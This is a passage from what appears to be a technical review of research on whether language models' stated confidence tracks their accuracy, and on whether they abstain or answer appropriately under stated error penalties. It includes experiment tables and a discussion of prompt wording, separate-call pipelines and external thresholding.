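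The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for stated confidence and accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too, so the finding means that the probes rely on largely different information, not that the model actively separates that information.

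The steering experiment on Gemma 4 in the previous section showed that activity linked to stated confidence can change the decision as well as predict it. In Gemma 3, the steering vectors for stated confidence and token-probability confidence were so similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means the same direction) that Kumaran did not try to separate them.

### Predicting which answers a model withholds, but not how many

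Kumaran's results are compatible with RiskEval's flat abstention rates, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, not how many the model withholds.

Suppose a model produces ten answers and states these confidence figures: 95%, 92%, 88%, 82%, 78%, 72%, 66%, 58%, 45% and 35%. It always withholds the three answers with the lowest figures, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If the figures are accurate, the results are as follows.

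| Error penalty | Answer threshold | Answers withheld | Answers it should withhold | Choices that match the threshold | Expected total score | Expected score if it followed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 9 of 10 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 5 | 8 of 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 8 | 5 of 10 | −5.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 3 | 10 | 3 of 10 | −121.3 | 0 |

Stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly in every row, because every answer the model withholds has a lower stated confidence than any answer it gives. But its decisions to abstain do not change with the penalty at all, and it loses heavily when the penalty is high.

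When Kumaran removed the warning to be cautious from the final prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The answers and ratings were the same ones as before, and GPT-4o's numerical confidence remained a good predictor of which answers it withheld (0.84 with the warning, 0.82 without). Kumaran set no penalties, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have had a similar effect.

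This reading of stated confidence weakens part of Wang and colleagues' argument. If the figure partly reflects readiness to commit, low policy consistency doesn't prove that a model acted against its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. High consistency can also be misleading. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the open models Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 chose largely in line with their stated confidence, but only because that confidence was almost always above the threshold and they almost always answered. The flat abstention rates in RiskEval are still a failure, whatever the figure measures.

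### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A user may care more about whether the figure leads to good decisions than about what it reflects inside the model. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score to measure this. The model answers every question and states a confidence s, so the score doesn't involve the model's own decisions to abstain, despite its name. The score is the average reward a user would get by keeping the answer only when s is at least some threshold t, with every threshold from 0 to 1 counting equally.

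At each threshold, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), which is the matching error penalty, and a discarded one earns 0. Users with thresholds above s discard the answer, so only thresholds up to s contribute. Averaging over all of them gives:

- s for a correct answer;
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm.

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% stated confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. If a model states confidence s and its true probability of being correct is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so a model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. A model that always states 0%, which amounts to always abstaining, scores 0.

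Wu and colleagues tested twelve older models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. All twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on medical exam questions from MedQA, but below zero on SimpleQA, where users who trusted the confidence figures would have done worse on average than users who discarded every answer. Much of the difference between the two tests comes from accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the MedQA questions correctly and scored 0.76, but it would have scored 0.72 by stating 92% confidence in every answer.

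The researchers tried two remedies on five of the models. The first was a prompt asking for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1. The second was recalibration, which used 1,000 separate questions to measure how often answers with each stated figure were correct. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy every time.

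| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Score, original prompt | Score, three candidates | Score, recalibrated | Score, stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

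Both remedies removed most of the loss, but the recalibrated figures did little or no better than a single number repeated for every question. After recalibration, users had reason to distrust these models' answers on SimpleQA but little help in identifying the correct ones.

The score is very sensitive to answers stated with near certainty. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68% and 69%), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because Llama was nearly certain of more of its wrong answers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that one such error can dominate the result. The formula gives an infinite loss for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, so Wu and colleagues capped confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to 8.2 points. A cap of 99% would have limited it to 3.6 and made the worst scores look much less severe.

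Equal weighting also gives half the total weight to thresholds below 50%, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Wu and colleagues offer versions that give more weight to high thresholds. Under the strictest of these, GPT-4o's score on a set of competition maths problems fell from −5.1 to −13.6.

### Choosing a cut-off for stated confidence

Someone who wants to be right at least 90% of the time might keep only the answers for which a model states 90% confidence or more. This works only if those answers are right that often, and models differ in how their stated confidence relates to their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several newer models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right, but their average stated confidence was 97.9% and 89.3% respectively.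 Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% on average and got 84.3% right. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found wide differences. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its accuracy on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score (0.367) and mostly gave figures near 25% or above 80%.

The same model can also give different figures when the prompt changes. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that slightly different prompts to small Qwen2.5 models produced confidence figures that barely correlated. In Kumaran's experiment, the correlation between a model's labelled and numerical ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. A confidence cut-off therefore needs testing with the exact prompt and the kind of questions it is meant for.

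The test is to count how often answers at or above the cut-off are correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did a similar count for EF-8B, a small forecasting model, and found that forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time. At an error penalty of 9, a forecast with a 70% chance of being right loses 2 points on average, whereas one with a 93% chance would gain 0.3.

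Sometimes no confidence cut-off is high enough to make a model's success reliable, but the figures are still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine of the 87. It rated nine conjectures at 80% or more and settled three of those. The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71, so they could help a mathematician decide which conjectures to give the model first, but not whether to trust it to succeed.

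Other signals, where available, may work better than stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers was less well calibrated than stated confidence but had about twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the model's average accuracy. For EF-8B, a probe of the model's activations ranked forecasts about as well as its stated confidence (both had an AUROC of about 0.76), with less than half the calibration error. Asking for a confidence figure can help even if nobody uses it. Lei and colleagues found that asking made token probabilities better at ranking responses, perhaps because it led the models to express more of their uncertainty as they answered.

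## Whether models can weigh odds and penalties while answering a question

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) argue that when models fail to weigh their confidence against the penalty for a wrong answer, it is because they don't combine the necessary skills while answering a question, rather than because they lack one of them. They divide the decision into three skills: answering the question, estimating the chance that the answer is right, and using that chance to work out whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected score.

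The researchers tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The four-option questions came from MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Abstaining always earned 0 points, while the points for correct and wrong answers varied. At the harshest setting, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so answering was worthwhile only above 89% confidence. At the most lenient setting, a correct answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, which lowered the threshold to 11%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that setting a model should answer every question, even if it has to guess.

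### The same payoffs with and without a question

The prompt stated the payoffs, told the model to score as high as possible, and asked it to reason before choosing an option or abstaining. To test the arithmetic alone, Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a gamble that had the same payoffs. One of four boxes held a prize, and the model could open a box or leave them all closed. They wrote 100 versions, with doors, curtains or playing cards in place of boxes, to measure how often a model declined to play.

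The table shows how often three of the models declined GPQA questions and gambles. It includes two extreme settings that the researchers added for this comparison.

| Points for correct / wrong | Average result of a random pick | GPT-4o: questions | GPT-4o: gambles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: gambles | Gemini 1.5 Pro: questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro: gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
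| 0 / −1 | −0.75 | 7% | 99% | 42% | 93% | 6% | 98% |
| 1 / −8 | −5.75 | 6% | 100% | 22% | 97% | 5% | 99% |
| 1 / −4 | −2.75 | 4% | 100% | 16% | 98% | 4% | 99% |
| 4 / −1 | 0.25 | 4% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 8 / −1 | 1.25 | 3% | 1% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The top row is the most informative because a correct answer earns nothing and an error loses a point, so a model can't gain by answering. The models still abstained on only 6% to 42% of the questions, compared with 93% to 99% of the gambles. Poor confidence estimates can't easily explain this, because abstaining is the better choice at any level of confidence short of complete certainty. A model that was completely certain of its answer would expect to lose nothing by giving it.

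At penalties of 4 and 8, the questions and gambles are less comparable. The gamble has a 25% chance of success, whereas these models answered 50% to 57% of the GPQA questions correctly and may have believed they were doing much better. Overconfidence alone could therefore explain their low abstention rates, without any failure to combine skills.

In all six rows, a model could also have chosen correctly without any calculation, just by checking whether the penalty was larger than the reward. The abstention rates don't show whether the models took the odds into account, because the odds never changed. A gamble with an 85% chance of winning 1 point and a 15% chance of losing 8 would have been a harder test, since it looks attractive but loses 0.35 points on average.

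The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they did the arithmetic. For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, researchers read 100 replies to gambles and 100 replies to questions. They found expected-value calculations in 95 of the gamble replies and four of the question replies, and all four in the question replies were correct.

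One of the published replies shows how the calculation should go. With 95% confidence, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, the expected score for answering is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining, so the model should answer. Another reply gave the same confidence under the same payoffs but contained no calculation, only the argument that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. That reasoning led towards excessive caution, although at this penalty the models usually erred by answering too often.

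The later version concludes that the models can use expected values but don't do so reliably when they also have a question to answer. The reading of the replies supports this, but the gamble both removed the question and gave the model the odds, which it has to estimate when answering a question. Whether the prompt states the odds can affect a model's choices even when there is no question to answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices between gambles when the prompt described the odds and when it gave only a history of past outcomes. All the models chose differently in the two cases, but the difference was considerable for conversational models and modest for reasoning models.

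### One prompt or three

If the models have the skills but don't combine them, guiding them through the steps should help. Wu and colleagues tried this in two ways. One was a single prompt that stated the payoffs and listed the steps: answer the question, give a confidence figure, then decide whether to submit the answer. The other used a separate call to the model for each step:

1. The model answered the question, with no mention of payoffs or abstaining.
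2. It saw the question and its chosen option, and gave a confidence figure.
3. It saw the question, its option, its confidence and the payoffs, and decided whether to submit the answer.

The table gives the average scores of the six models when a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 8.

| Questions | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Steps listed in one prompt | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
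| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Stating the payoffs helped slightly, and listing the steps added almost nothing. Using separate calls cut the loss by more than half on every question set. The answering call used the same prompt as the version without payoffs, so the improvement came from the decisions to abstain.

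On GPQA, though, all six models still scored below 0, the score for never answering. GPT-4o came closest, improving from −3.21 with the payoffs stated to −0.05 with separate calls, but it could have done that by abstaining on nearly every question. Its results on the easier question sets are more impressive. On MedQA, it scored 0.15 when it answered without knowing the payoffs and 0.48 with separate calls, so it must have withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones.

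Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to separate calls bringing out the models' ability to reason with expected values. They had GPT-4o mini classify the replies by whether they contained an expected-value calculation. These are the results for GPQA at a penalty of 8:

| Model | Calculated expected value, steps listed | Calculated expected value, separate calls | Score, steps listed | Score, separate calls |
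|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | −3.29 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 98% | −1.76 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 59% | −2.90 | −2.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 19% | −3.82 | −1.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 16% | −4.50 | −3.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 10% | −4.33 | −0.97 |

GPT-4o fits the explanation well, but GPT-4o mini does not, because it gained more than any other model even though it calculated an expected value in only about a tenth of its replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the calculation in most of its replies and gained the least. A correct calculation doesn't help if the confidence figure is too high, and Gemini's calibration error on these questions was 0.30.

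GPT-4o mini seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general. Separate calls left its answers unchanged, so its abstention rate can be estimated from how far its score moved towards 0. If it withheld right and wrong answers equally often, it abstained on about 78% of the GPQA questions at penalties of both 4 and 8. It would also have abstained on about half of them when a correct answer earned 4 and a wrong one lost 1, although it should have answered every question at that setting. By the same estimate, GPT-4o abstained on about 1% of the questions at that setting, 21% at a penalty of 4 and 98% at a penalty of 8. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the payoffs, while much of GPT-4o mini's gain came from a general tendency to abstain, which helps when the penalty is high.

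GPT-4o's jump from 21% to 98% also had a strange result. The model scored far worse on GPQA at a penalty of 4 (−1.12) than at a penalty of 8 (−0.05), probably because many of its confidence figures fell between 80% and 89%, high enough to justify answering at the lower penalty but not at the higher one. Only about half of its answers were right, so it submitted many wrong ones at the lower penalty.

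### Abstaining when guessing pays

When a correct answer earned more than a wrong one lost, giving models the payoffs and the option to abstain slightly lowered their average scores. With a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1, the average GPQA score, as a share of the maximum, fell from 0.410 to 0.400 when the prompt stated the payoffs. Listing the steps lowered it to 0.392, and separate calls lowered it to 0.364. The models still abstained on some questions, even though guessing had a positive expected score.

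GPT-4o mini accounted for most of the drop in scores from separate calls. Its score fell from 0.320 to 0.140, while GPT-4o's hardly changed (0.444 and 0.442), so separate calls don't necessarily make a model too cautious.

Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to abstain when guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. This works for their multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. A question without options has no such minimum, and a guess at an obscure date might have less than an 11% chance of being right. The recommendation also requires a person to decide whether the stakes are low, which is part of the decision the model was supposed to make.

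### What the separate calls changed

Both methods of guiding the model had it state its confidence before deciding. So even with the single prompt, the model had a figure to calculate with, but it rarely did the calculation. This is evidence against the idea that models fail at questions only because they aren't given the odds.

Unlike the single prompt, the separate calls also hid the payoffs until the final decision, gave the deciding call only one task, and showed the model its chosen option without the reasoning that led to it. Seeing that reasoning might have persuaded the model that the answer was right. Wu and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their main comparison can't show which of them mattered.

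They ran one partial test, using the MMLU questions at a penalty of 8. When they put the model's reasoning back into the call that asked for confidence, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.323 to 0.314, and GPT-4o mini's fell from −0.010 to −0.127. Both scores were still far above those the models got when one prompt listed the steps (−0.169 and −0.683). Hiding the reasoning from the confidence call therefore explains little of the improvement. Hiding it from the call that made the decision may have mattered more, but this test did not cover that.

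Even when the decision was made in a separate call, the model still saw its answer, labelled "your predicted answer", so a tendency to stand by its own choices could still have affected the decision. Showing the model an answer labelled as someone else's would have tested for that tendency.

Another way to keep an existing answer from influencing the model's decision is to have it decide before it attempts the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. In one short reply per contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The models' choices largely followed their own estimates. They were unable to do half of the tasks, and they lost money mainly because their estimates were too high.

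This suggests that models can act on a confidence figure without separate calls, at least before they have produced an answer. But the test was generous, because Barkan and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that best matched each model's choices, and a model that accepts nearly everything will match a very low threshold almost perfectly. The payoffs also never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have demanded more confidence at a higher penalty. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, finding that confidence figures from ordinary question-and-answer tests did not align with models' behaviour in interactive tasks.

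*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* later tested more directly whether estimating the odds is the problem, by keeping the question and the model's answer and supplying a probability.

### Whether newer models need the separation

Reasoning models might be expected to work through the three steps unprompted. Wu and colleagues tested two from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA:

| Model and error penalty | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Steps listed in one prompt | Separate calls |
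|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 8 | −1.69 | −1.74 | −1.94 | −0.52 |
| o3-mini, 4 | −0.50 | −0.54 | −2.74 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 | −1.68 | −1.41 | −1.68 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −2.72 | −0.17 |

Separate calls again helped a lot, though never answering would still have scored higher. The later version of the paper gives the same figures and adds no newer reasoning models. Two of the scores for listed steps look like errors. At a penalty of 4, both models scored almost exactly −2.75, the score expected from random guessing on every question, yet both answer about 70% of these questions correctly. A fault in extracting their answers seems more likely than a sudden loss of ability.

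More recent work suggests that models can weigh odds and penalties in a single reply if the prompt tells them to do the calculation. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models descriptions of real cases, such as a student who might drop out. Each model had to estimate the probability of the event and choose whether to act, given the penalties for acting needlessly and for failing to act.

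When the models gave only a probability and a choice, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability in the same reply. The researchers then tried telling the models to estimate the probability, match the costs to the actions and compare the expected values. With this prompt, the share of contradictory choices fell to 5% to 8% for three of the models, including the largest from each family, but was 15% to 50% for the other three. Wu and colleagues' list of steps asked for reasoning before the final choice but didn't tell the model to compare expected values. Adding that instruction might have reduced the need for separate calls.

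Yamin and colleagues also found that adding penalties to a prompt shifted the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, beyond the normal variation between replies, although the evidence about the case was the same. This is a reason to withhold the payoffs while a model estimates its chances. The equivalent effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment was probably small, since average calibration error on GPQA was 0.34 with the steps listed and 0.31 with separate calls.

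Stronger models seem to handle the whole decision better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting results of social science experiments. They described the same decision in three ways, giving the model either the probability above which it should act, how much worse one kind of error was than the other, or the payoffs of a bet. For example, a 10% threshold is equivalent to treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

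The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the probability at which it was as likely to act as not. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds and behaved much the same whether the prompt stated the threshold as a percentage or left the model to work it out from costs or bets. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further from the correct thresholds and responded differently to equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

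At least one 2026 model can therefore convert penalties into a threshold without separate calls. But Smolin and Wilder, like Yamin and colleagues, asked about outside events, so the models had no answers of their own to defend or withhold. Smolin and Wilder also used low thresholds, between 5% and 33%, whereas the heaviest penalties in Wang and colleagues' test required near certainty. Neither 2026 study repeated Wu and colleagues' comparison on questions the model answers itself, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models would still benefit from separate calls.

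## The difference between using an abstention format and following a threshold

A prompt that states a scoring rule usually gives the model the option to abstain and sets a threshold for how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it. If the model then abstains more often, it may be responding to either the option or the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, varied the two separately. Small open models abstained far more when the prompt gave them a phrase for abstaining, but hardly changed their behaviour when the threshold rose.

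### Changing the format and the threshold separately

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Three came from each of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The last checkpoint in each family was the released model. Moon also used eight other models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, for exploratory comparisons.

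The full set had 1,000 factual questions with short answers, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. The comparison of formats used 500 of them.

The scoring rule followed the wording of Kalai and colleagues. For a threshold of 75%, the prompt included the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and a statement that abstaining would be "scored at 75% correct". In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the format line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon combined each format with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and with no scoring rule.

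The table shows how often the models abstained.

| Model | No format line: no rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | Format line: no rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
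| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 28% | 32% | 29% | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the format line raised the 12 checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule required models to abstain more as the threshold rose.

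With the format line, the model already abstained on 93% of the questions at the lowest threshold, so abstention had little room to rise. But it had plenty of room without the line. Four of the other models had room even with the line, abstaining on 38% to 66% of the questions, yet their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

A model that follows the threshold should still abstain equally often at 50% and 90% if it is either nearly certain or very doubtful about every question, so a flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model ignored the threshold. But such a model should also make much the same decisions with and without the format line, because the line doesn't change the threshold. The 12 checkpoints' abstention rates at 75% differed by 71 points between the two formats, so in at least one format they can't have been applying the threshold to a stable estimate of their chances of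 being right.

If the format line made the answers worse by leaving no room for reasoning, the effect seems too small to matter. On the questions the models answered with the line, they were only two to four points less accurate than on the same questions under an instruction never to abstain, a difference within the margin of error.

### How much the wording matters

Moon also tried other wordings on the 12 checkpoints. All but one of them set the same 75% threshold.

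| Wording | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% |
| Original rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, and otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Rule stated as points, with 3 points lost for an error | 24% |
| Paraphrase that gives "I don't know" as the reply to use below 75%, with its score | 35% |
| No threshold, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 55% |
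| Original rule, plus the format line | 91% |

The instruction with no threshold produced more abstention than every other instruction except the format line. The format line both supplies a phrase for abstaining and restricts the form of the reply, so either could explain its effect. The phrase seems to matter more, because asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while suggesting "I don't know" without restricting the reply raised it.

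Studies of newer commercial models also found that wording had large effects. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice maths questions and let models choose a remaining option or abstain. They looked at the questions each model had reliably answered correctly before the removal. When the prompt told Gemini 3 Flash to abstain if no option was valid, it chose a wrong option on about 10% of these questions, whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. The share rose to 31% when the prompt gave only the scoring rule. All six models in this comparison did better with the explicit instruction to abstain.

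These results are better evidence about the effect of wording than about the effect of penalties. A correct answer earned 4 points, so the three penalties correspond to thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. At all three, a model should have abstained if it noticed that the correct option was missing and answered if it was fairly confident in a wrong option. The explicit instruction also gave the models a useful hint that the right answer might be missing.

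Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third choice to logic questions that all had a true-or-false answer. Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

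Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer many of these questions but abstained because "Unknown" was offered as an option. Without that option, the models got about 66% of the questions they had declined right. Guessing would have given 50%, though, so they may have known the answer to only about a third of them and guessed the rest. "Unknown" can also be a real answer to a logic question, when the premises don't settle it. The models nearly always gave that reason when asked why they had chosen it, so some of the apparent abstentions may have been mistakes in logic. On ordinary four-option questions, adding "Unknown" had little effect.

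### Decisions that reverse as the threshold rises

A model that abstains from a question at one threshold should also abstain at every higher threshold. For example, if it abstains at 50% because it gives its answer a 40% chance of being right, it should also abstain at 75% and 90%. Moon tested this consistency by checking each question at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99% without the format line.

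On average, the checkpoints broke the pattern on 13.5% of the questions. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints broke it on 30% to 40%, and the other nine on 1% to 9%.

Having few reversals doesn't show that a model follows the threshold, because a model that always answers or always abstains has none. OLMo 2 had the fewest reversals, but it answered about 95% of the questions at every threshold, so it had few abstentions to reverse.

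The test assumes that a model's estimate of its chances stays the same when the threshold changes, which may not be true. Yamin and colleagues found that stating penalties shifted models' probability estimates even when the evidence was the same. Some decisions may also be so close that any small change to the prompt reverses them. Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions from the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, and all five made the same decision on only 45% of the questions. Such instability could explain many of the reversals, but it is less likely to explain the 5.5-point fall in average abstention, since random reversals should largely cancel out.

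With the format line, reversals were rare. This could also occur if a model followed the threshold but assigned almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. For the released OLMo 3, that would have to be true of 483 of the 500 questions. Such low confidence would be plausible, because the model got only 32% of those questions right when it had to answer them. But when Moon asked the model how likely its answers were to be correct, it gave a probability of at least 90% for 93% of them. If it had applied the threshold to those probabilities, it would have answered nearly every question.

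### Telling the model how likely its answer is to be correct

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right, so Moon gave the models an estimate. On 50 questions, Moon showed a model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probabilities ranged from 20% to 95% and were invented, with no connection to whether the answer was right.

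Moon scored the models by comparing their choices at thresholds of 50% and 90%:

1. At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model should give the answer under the lower threshold and abstain under the higher one. Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between the two.
2. At 20%, 40% and 95%, the correct choice is the same under both thresholds. Moon measured the fall here too, which captures any general reluctance to answer when the prompt contains a higher number.
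3. The score is the first fall minus the second. It is 1 for a model that follows the rule perfectly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the best of them, the released OLMo 3, scored 0.093.

The score heavily penalizes gradual switching. A model with the correct switching points would score only 0.22 if it switched about as gradually as the released OLMo 3 did, and 0.05 if its switch was half as steep. But the released OLMo 3's switching points were wrong too. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain when the stated probability was 55%, 64% and 68%, respectively. Moon's fitted curves imply that, when told its answer had an 80% chance of being correct, it would give the answer about 76% of the time at the 50% threshold and 64% at the 90% threshold. Following the thresholds would have meant answering 100% and 0%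 of the time. Tulu 3's switching points were all below 20% and fell as the threshold rose, when they should have risen.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also relied about equally on the supplied probability and on their own assessment of the answer, so their choices may partly reflect a different estimate from the one in the prompt. OLMo 3 is the clearest case of a model that used the supplied probability but barely adjusted for the threshold, because it relied almost entirely on that figure.

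The gambles in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* both supplied the odds and removed the question, so it was unclear which change made the decision easier. In Moon's experiment, supplying the odds alone was not enough, but also removing the question raised the average score to 0.182. The Tulu 3 checkpoints improved most, from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51, so they could partly apply a threshold but hardly did so when the prompt included a real question and their own answer. OLMo 2 stayed below 0.05 with or without the question. Moon used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold in the version without a question, so these scores could depend on the prompt's wording.

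Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with a question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, although Moon tested them on only 20 questions. Yet when these models had to answer questions themselves, with the format line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could compare a supplied probability with a threshold, but this didn't lead them to do the same when they had to supply the probability themselves.

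### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, a separate program can do it. Moon tested a simple version on the same 500 questions:

1. The model answered every question, under an instruction never to abstain.
2. In a new conversation, it saw the question and its answer and judged whether the answer was correct. Moon recorded the probability it gave to "True", a measure known as P(True).
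3. Moon converted this raw score into an estimated chance of being correct, using a curve fitted to how often answers with similar scores were right. The curve for each question came from other questions.
4. The program released the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold.

Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers released. Whether the score improves depends on how good the estimates are. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the format line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The scores are normalised so that never answering earns 0.

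| | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, format line | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Questions answered, external threshold | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| Accuracy when answering, format line | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy when answering, external threshold | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Score, format line | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Score, external threshold | 0.092 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
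| Score if only correct answers were released | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

At 50%, the external threshold did clearly better for every checkpoint. The gain seems to come from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When Moon used P(True) to choose the same number of questions as a model had answered with the format line, accuracy was only two to four points higher, and the difference could have been chance.

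At 75%, the difference of 0.004 was within the margin of error. At 90%, the external threshold had a small advantage, which would have disappeared if about three replies per checkpoint had been graded differently. The external threshold also achieved little of the possible benefit at high thresholds. Releasing only the correct answers would have scored 0.119 at 75%, about ten times the external threshold's score.

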